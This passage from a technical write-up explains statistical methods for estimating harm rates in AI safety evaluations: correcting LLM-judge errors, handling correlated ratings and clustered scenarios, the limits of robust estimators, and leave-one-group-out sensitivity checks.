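$\bar J$ is the share of responses that the judge flags, and $\bar H$ is the share that humans label harmful. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge, from $\lambda = 0$, which uses only the human labels, to $\lambda = 1$, which gives the judge full weight. A refinement called power tuning estimates the best weight from the data.

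The table gives approximate standard errors for 200 randomly chosen human labels and 10,000 judged responses, with the same judge and a harm rate of 1%.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.70 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 1.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 0.60 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction, error rates known exactly | 0.19 points |

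At full weight, the judge's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. The best weight is about 0.3, and the improvement over human labels alone is modest. The gap between the last two rows, which Feng and colleagues call the "Oracle Gap", is the loss from not knowing the judge's error rates.

Arawjo tested prediction-powered versions of nine standard hypothesis tests in the evalstats software package. In simulations with many kinds of judge bias, false positives stayed near the intended 5% as long as humans labelled a random sample. Without correction, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect) could lead to false positives in about 37% of tests.

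The benefit depends on the squared correlation $r^2$ between judge and human labels. With $n_H$ human labels among $N$ judged responses, the effective number of human labels is

$$\frac{n_H}{1-r^2\,(1-n_H/N)}.$$

As a rule of thumb, Arawjo recommends an $r^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. An $r^2$ of 0.4 increases the effective number of labels by about half. But $r^2$ depends on the harm rate as well as the judge. For the judge in the example, it is 0.78 when half of responses are harmful, 0.27 at a harm rate of 1% and 0.04 at 0.1%. A judge that passes validation on a balanced set may therefore be nearly useless on ordinary traffic.

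The recommended minimum of 30 human labels is also too small for rare harms. If 1% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of containing no harmful ones, which would leave no data for estimating how often the judge misses harm.

| Approach | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected test (Feng and colleagues) | The judge's error rates carry over, and samples are large | Controlled false certifications in experiments, but usually had less power than prediction-powered inference |
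| Constrained maximum likelihood (Shen and colleagues) | The error rates carry over and lie within the chosen intervals | Up to about 9% lower squared error, or 30% with separate groups |
| Prediction-powered inference (Arawjo) | Humans label a random sample of the judged responses | Close to the intended error rate in simulations, with little benefit from a weakly correlated judge |

Prediction-powered inference seems the safest default for a harm rate, because the evaluator can guarantee its main assumption by choosing the labelled responses at random. The other approaches are more useful when the evaluator already has a large calibration set and good reason to think the judge behaves the same way on the new responses.

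### Asking the same judge ten times

Asking a judge to rate each response several times and taking the majority vote can reduce random mistakes, but it won't correct mistakes the judge repeats.

A false positive rate of 2% could mean that the judge has a 2% chance of flagging each harmless response. A majority vote over ten independent ratings would then almost never flag a harmless response. Or the judge could always flag the same 2% of harmless responses, in which case more votes would not help.

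Real judges seem closer to the second case. The 1.07 to 1.81 effective ratings mentioned earlier come from *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, which asked seven open-weight models whether answers to reasoning problems in the VerifyBench benchmark agreed with a reference answer, using three prompts, one of which withheld the reference answer. The models never saw the human labels, which were used only to measure their errors. Among answers with the same true label, the correlation $\rho$ between two ratings of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

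By the design effect formula, $K$ ratings of one answer are worth

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho} = \frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/K}$$

independent ratings. As $K$ grows, $(1-\rho)/K$ vanishes and the value approaches $1/\rho$. With a $\rho$ of 0.5, even unlimited ratings are worth only two independent ones, and with a $\rho$ of 0.93 they are worth 1.08.

The paper also simulated majority votes with a judge whose false positive rate was 15% and whose sensitivity was 90%, at a true rate of 30%. A single rating overestimated the rate by about 7 points. Majority votes of ten removed almost all of this bias when ratings were independent, but the bias was 6.6 points at a $\rho$ of 0.5 and 8.2 points at 0.9. The 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% of the time with independent ratings, 40% at a $\rho$ of 0.5, and 21% at 0.9.

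Voting helps little with rare harms for the same reason. If the false positive rate is 2%, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the judge's probability of flagging a response follows a beta distribution across responses, requiring at least six flags out of ten lowers the false positive rate only to about 1.3%. That is still higher than a true harm rate of 1%. Using several different judges might help more, but only if they don't misread the same responses.

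Repeated ratings also add little to a calibration set. Ten ratings of each of 100 harmless responses give 1,000 labels, but if the ratings of each response are as correlated as on VerifyBench, those labels are equivalent to only 107 to 181 independent ones. Using 1,000 in the variance formula would then understate the standard error of the false positive rate by a factor of more than two.

Some statistical models estimate a judge's error rates without human labels, using disagreements among its repeated ratings of the same item. A version that assumed the ratings were independent underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and data set. Its 95% intervals for the false positive rate never contained the value calculated from human labels. Allowing for correlation between ratings raised coverage to about 90% on VerifyBench, but the intervals were 53 percentage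 points wide on average, which is far too wide to correct a harm rate near 1%.

### Clustered trials and clustered mistakes

The variance formula assumes independent responses, but both harms and judge errors can cluster. For example, a judge may mistake a scenario about household chemicals for a weapon request and flag most of the harmless answers to it. An evaluator therefore needs to account for clusters in both the calibration set and the test.

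When the test and calibration sets use different scenarios, each term in the variance formula can have its own design effect. Suppose the 10,000 test responses come from 500 scenarios with 20 responses each, and the calibration set has 2,000 harmless responses from 100 scenarios with 20 each, plus 100 independent harmful responses. If flags in the test set and false positives in the calibration set both have a $\rho$ of 0.1 within scenarios, each has a design effect of 2.9.

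| Clustering included | Standard error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 points |
| Test set only | 0.48 points |
| Test set and calibration set | 0.68 points |

The cluster bootstrap can do the same calculation without an estimate of $\rho$. In each repetition, the evaluator resamples whole scenarios from both sets, then recalculates the flagged rate, the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate, and the corrected harm rate.

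If a scenario appears in both the test and calibration sets, each bootstrap draw should keep its responses from the two sets together, because the same misreading affects both. The bootstrap can still fail if the calibration set has only a few scenarios or no false positives. A larger calibration set should therefore include new scenarios, not just more responses to the old ones.

### Error rates that have to carry over

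Every correction uses the judge's errors on one set of responses to adjust the judge's results on another. The methods differ in which changes between the two sets make them invalid.

Suppose half of the calibration responses and 1% of the test responses are harmful, and the judge's error rates are the same on both sets. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 1%, because it uses only $s$ and $f$ from the calibration set. Prediction-powered inference at full weight would give 6.9%, because it would add the 4 points by which the judge underestimates harm on the balanced set, even though the judge overestimates harm on the test set. But if the false positive rate rises from 2% to 3% on new data, the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates gives 2.1%. Prediction-powered inference can account for the change by using labels from a random sample of the new data.

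Lee and colleagues call their estimator unbiased under distribution shift, but the claim covers only changes in how common each true label is. They acknowledge that response length, style and prompt type could also change the judge's error rates, and suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long responses. Separate rates don't solve the problem if a new model writes in a style that the calibration set lacks. A judge calibrated on short refusals might flag a longer refusal that explains why a request is dangerous.

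The way a team collects its calibration set can also bias the estimated error rates. If humans review only the responses the judge flagged, the set contains no missed harms, so the measured sensitivity is 100% no matter how many the judge missed. The human labels may be incomplete too. When Zhang and colleagues had two annotators check the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect.

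An evaluator can avoid relying on old error rates by having humans check every flagged response and a random sample of the rest. In the example, the judge flags 288 of 10,000 responses, and humans confirm that 90 are harmful, or 0.9% of the total. They then label a random 1,000 of the 9,712 unflagged responses. If one of these is harmful, the estimated harm rate is $0.9\% + 97.1\% \times 0.1\%$, or about 1%.

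The standard error is about 0.14 points, compared with 0.28 if humans had labelled 1,288 randomly chosen responses. The method is the weighted sampling described earlier, with the judge as the filter, and it requires no assumption about the judge's sensitivity or false positive rate. A less accurate judge would make the estimate less precise or require more human labels, but wouldn't bias it. Pinterest's system could use the same kind of check, because its weights correct for how it selects items but not for mistakes by the language model that labels them.

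## Robust estimators: where they help and where they hide harm

Evaluators can't always check every flagged response by hand, and scores can be wrong for other reasons, such as when the software can't read a judge's output. Robust estimators are statistics that change little when a minority of the observations are wrong, even if nobody knows which ones. They do this by limiting the influence of extreme values, but in a safety evaluation the harmful outcomes are usually the extreme values.

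### Four estimators and what they protect against

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of the observations that someone would have to replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of $n$ numbers it is $1/n$, because a single huge number can move the mean anywhere. The best possible value is about one half, since a faulty majority could pass for the truth. (Econometricians' breakdown point, used earlier for contamination bounds, describes a claim instead of an estimator.)

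The influence function measures how far the estimate moves when a value $x$ gets slightly more weight. For the mean, it is $x$ minus the mean, which grows without limit as $x$ does. For a robust estimator, it levels off.

Suppose a judge rates the severity of ten responses from 0 to 10 and gives 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 9, but a software fault records the 9 as 90. The mean rises from 3.0 to 11.1. Four common robust estimators handle the faulty score in different ways:

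- The median is the middle score after sorting, or the average of the middle two, which here is 2.5. Only the side on which a score falls matters, not its distance, so the breakdown point is one half.
- The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the scores from each end and averages the rest. Dropping 10% from each end removes the 0 and the 90 and gives 2.6. It fails if the faulty scores at one end outnumber the scores dropped there.
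- The Huber estimator lets scores within a distance $\delta$ of the centre pull in proportion to their distance, and caps the pull of all others at $\delta$. With $\delta = 2$ it gives 2.6. Its breakdown point is one half.
- The median of means splits the scores at random into equal groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. One split into five pairs gives 2.5, because the 90 spoils only one pair. It protects against occasional very large values, but three faulty scores in three different pairs would defeat it.

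Formally, the Huber estimator is the centre $\theta$ that minimises the sum of $H_\delta(x-\theta)$ over all scores, where

$$H_\delta(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le \delta, \\ \delta\left(|r| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The Huber estimator approaches the median as $\delta$ shrinks to zero and the mean as $\delta$ grows (Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov, 2025, *LARP*).

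Each of the four estimators would give the same result even if the software had recorded the 9 correctly, because none can distinguish a faulty extreme score from a real one. The true mean would then be 3.0, and each estimator would understate the average severity.

### Why they fail for harm rates

When outcomes are coded 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, a robust estimate can be zero even though some trials ended in harm. If 2 of 100 trials end in harm, the median is zero. A trimmed mean that drops 5% from each end is also zero, because it discards both harmful outcomes. The Huber estimator with $\delta = 0.1$ gives about 0.2%, a tenth of the observed 2% rate.

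The median of means does better if the groups are large enough for most of them to contain at least one harmful outcome. With 1,000 independent trials in ten groups of 100, it works tolerably at a harm rate of 2%. At a rate of 0.5%, each group has a 61% chance of containing no harmful outcomes, so the estimate is zero about 65% of the time.

Taking the median over scenarios can also hide harm that is concentrated in a minority of them. Suppose harm occurs in 3 of 24 scenarios. The median of the scenario rates is zero whether those three end in harm 1% of the time or always. Even if 11 of the 24 always ended in harm and the rest never did, for an overall rate of 46%, the median would still be zero.

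Robust estimators are also less needed for 0/1 outcomes, because a single outcome can move the mean by at most $1/n$. Wrong labels on 1% of trials could still double the estimate of a 1% harm rate, but a robust estimator can't correct this, because a false alarm and a real harm are both recorded as 1.

The same risk arises when a data provider removes outliers before publishing a data set. Minchev and colleagues study filters that must work for several later analyses at once, including one that keeps only observations ranked close to the median. Their error bound for this filter depends on how far the true mean can be from the median. With a harm rate of 2%, that distance is two percentage points, which is small on a scale from 0 to 1 but equal to the entire harm rate.

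### Severity scores and panels of judges

Robust estimators are more useful when all the observations measure the same thing. If five judges rate one response and four of them give it a severity of 2 or 3, a fifth rating of 10 may well be a mistake. But if five different responses receive those scores, the 10 may be the most important result in the evaluation. An evaluator can therefore use a robust estimator to combine the judges' scores for each response, then take the ordinary mean across responses.

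*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) develops a method for the first step. Earlier panels of AI judges averaged their scores. RoPoLL instead assumes Huber contamination, in which each judge usually gives a score centred on the truth but sometimes gives an arbitrary one. The chance of an arbitrary score, averaged over the panel, must be below one half. The basic theory also assumes that judges err independently.

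When software can't read a judge's output, it may record a zero for every score. Across 13 judges, this happened for an average of 0.59% of responses in HelpSteer 2, a collection of chatbot responses with human ratings, and 3.38% in its successor, HelpSteer 3. The smallest judge failed on 33% of the HelpSteer 3 sample. On a severity scale, a zero would mean "harmless", so these failures would hide harm. Since the software can detect these failures, the evaluator can record the scores as missing instead.

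RoPoLL is meant for faults that nobody has identified. Each judge scores several attributes of a response, such as its correctness and coherence, so its scores form a point in several dimensions. The method finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points:

1. Start from the average of the judges' points.
2. Weight each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate.
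3. Take the weighted average as the new estimate.
4. Repeat until the estimate stops moving.

With a single attribute, this gives the ordinary median, and with yes-or-no labels it gives the majority vote.

The guarantee has two parts. The first, which comes from earlier work, is purely geometric. If a share $1-\alpha$ of the judges is within a distance $r$ of the true score, with $\alpha$ below one half, the geometric median is within

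$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}}\; r$$

of it, wherever the other judges are. If two of three judges are close to the truth, the estimate can be off by at most $1.15r$. The second part bounds the probability that enough judges are that close, and it is weak for small panels. For three independent judges, the formula can never promise more than 31%.

Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three judges by replacing scores at random with faulty ones. In one test on HelpSteer 2, they set each attribute of a faulty score to its minimum or maximum at random. With 30% of scores faulty, the geometric median of one panel had a typical error of 1.18 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.45 for the average of the same three judges. At that rate, two or more of the three scores are faulty on 22% of responses, and the geometric median has no reliable majority on those responses.

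RoPoLL had its largest advantage when the faulty scores could be arbitrarily large, with a typical error of 9.2 points against 4,951 for averaging. This result is less relevant because both methods' errors make them useless on a four-point scale, and a simple check for impossible scores would have caught most of the faults. When faulty scores were all zeros or mirror images of the true scores, the two methods performed similarly. Without added faults, RoPoLL's error was at most 6.4% higher than that of averaging, a modest increase in exchange for protection. All the added faults were artificial, so it remains unclear how much RoPoLL helps with the mistakes judges make naturally.

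### When judges share an error

A robust rule follows the majority, which makes it worse than averaging when most judges make the same mistake. Suppose a response has a true severity of 8, but two of three judges miss the harm and give it a 1, while the third gives it an 8. The average is 3.3, but the median is 1 because it discards the only correct score.

Safety judges do share mistakes of this kind. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 AI judges to compare a response with the same response with an apology added at the start. Nine judges clearly favoured the version with the apology, although the apology did not make the rest of the response any safer. A panel of three drawn at random from the 11 would include at least two of these nine 95% of the time. Choosing the panel with these biases in mind reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

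More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of response pairs used in safety research. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.60, so by the design effect formula the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Adding judges of different sizes and strengths helped somewhat. A panel of 11 that mixed frontier and small open models was equivalent to 3.1 independent judges, and its majority vote was right 71% of the time.

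In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones on a test of logical inference. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. No rule for combining votes can recover the right answer from a unanimous wrong one. The more sophisticated rules Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when they used the correct answers.

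The best rule also depends on which judges share the errors. If a known subgroup is unreliable, an evaluator can count only agreement among judges outside it. If errors are spread across most of the panel, discounting agreement between correlated judges works better. Hossain and colleagues found no fixed rule that was best in both cases, and suggest using a small set of trusted labels to choose one.

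Those labels can also correct the estimate directly, as in prediction-powered inference. In one demonstration, Arawjo combined several judges and validated them at "substantial agreement" with humans, but still got a statistically significant finding that was false. Adding more judges from the same panel would not have revealed the error.

### Finding the data a result depends on

Robust statistics also offers a way to test a result without changing it. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask how much a conclusion could change after removing the small share of the data that influences it most. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one of about 16,500 observations changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit.

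Testing every subset is impractical. There are about a billion ways to remove four of 400 observations, and testing them all at one second each would take 33 years. Broderick and colleagues therefore use the influence function to estimate the effect of removing each observation, add up the largest effects, and repeat the analysis once without those observations.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, applied this method to AI leaderboards. A statistical model turns the user votes on Chatbot Arena into a score for each AI model, chosen so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. To check whether a few votes decide the order of two models, the method proceeds as follows:

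1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. For each vote, calculate how much the gap between the two scores would change if the vote had slightly less weight.
3. Select the votes whose removal should shrink the gap most, up to a chosen limit.
4. Refit the scores without those votes and see whether the order has changed.

The last step confirms every reversal the method reports, but the method can miss others.

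Removing 2 of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked below 40th, and surprising results like these have the most influence on the ranking. Changing the top model on MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions, required removing far more of the human judges' votes: 92 of 3,355, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's expert annotators and better questions may explain the difference. A wider gap between the top two models would also make the top position harder to change.

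These are worst cases, which ordinary error bars don't measure. Removing a random 1% of Chatbot Arena votes left the top model unchanged in 77% of trials. The finding also concerns rankings, and a tiny change in scores can reverse the order of two nearly tied models without either becoming noticeably better or worse.

### Leaving out one scenario, author or judge

An evaluator learns little about a harm rate by removing the most influential single outcomes, because those are the harmful ones. Removing 2% of the trials can always turn a harm rate of 2% into zero. An evaluator learns more by removing each group of trials that share a source, one group at a time, and reporting the range of the resulting harm rates.

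Suppose an evaluation has 24 scenarios with 20 prompts each. One scenario has 12 harmful outcomes, another has 8, a third has 4, and the rest have none, for an overall rate of 5%. Removing the worst scenario lowers the rate to 12/460, or 2.6%, while removing a scenario with no harmful outcomes raises it to 24/460, or 5.2%.

Six authors each wrote four scenarios, and one of them wrote the two worst. The counts are averages over three judges, who flagged 15, 18 and 39 responses respectively. Leaving out one author or one judge makes the ranges wider or narrower.

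| Left out | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| One author | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| One judge | 3.4% | 5.9% |

The results depend most on who the writers were. A different team might have found much less harm, or much more if several of its members had been as good at finding weaknesses. Because the judges differ, people should label the responses that only the third judge flagged.

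A method called the jackknife combines the 24 rates, each calculated with one scenario left out, into a standard error. In this example it is 3.0 percentage points, the same as the clustered standard error with the small-sample correction described earlier. The ranges are not confidence intervals, but they also show which scenario is responsible.

The check can miss problems in two cases. If two scenarios are versions of the same idea, removing one leaves the other in place, so evaluators should remove related scenarios together. And if no trial ended in harm, every rate in the range is zero, no matter how narrow the test was.

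### Changing the estimate or testing it

Robust estimation changes the number that an evaluator reports, while robust sensitivity analysis keeps the mean and shows how much it depends on a few groups. Robust estimation is useful when faults are common, nobody can check them individually, and most observations of the same thing are sound. A panel that scores thousands of responses may meet these conditions if its judges don't share many errors. Evaluators have to fix the estimation rule in advance, because a developer who decides how much data to trim after seeing the results could choose an amount that removes the harmful ones from the estimate.

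The case for sensitivity analysis is stronger for the harm rate itself, because users are exposed to the harm in extreme scenarios too. Broderick and colleagues recommend treating fragile results as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations, rather than discarding them. They also found that trimming outliers doesn't necessarily make a conclusion less fragile, so an evaluator who reports a trimmed mean would still need a sensitivity analysis.

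A range gives no corrected estimate, and a developer could use it to dismiss a finding as the product of a single scenario. Reading that scenario's transcripts usually shows whether the harm is real. The evaluator can exclude the scenario if its prompts are garbled, and report why. If the harm is real, the harm rate is still 5%, and the developer has learned that fixing one weakness could halve it.
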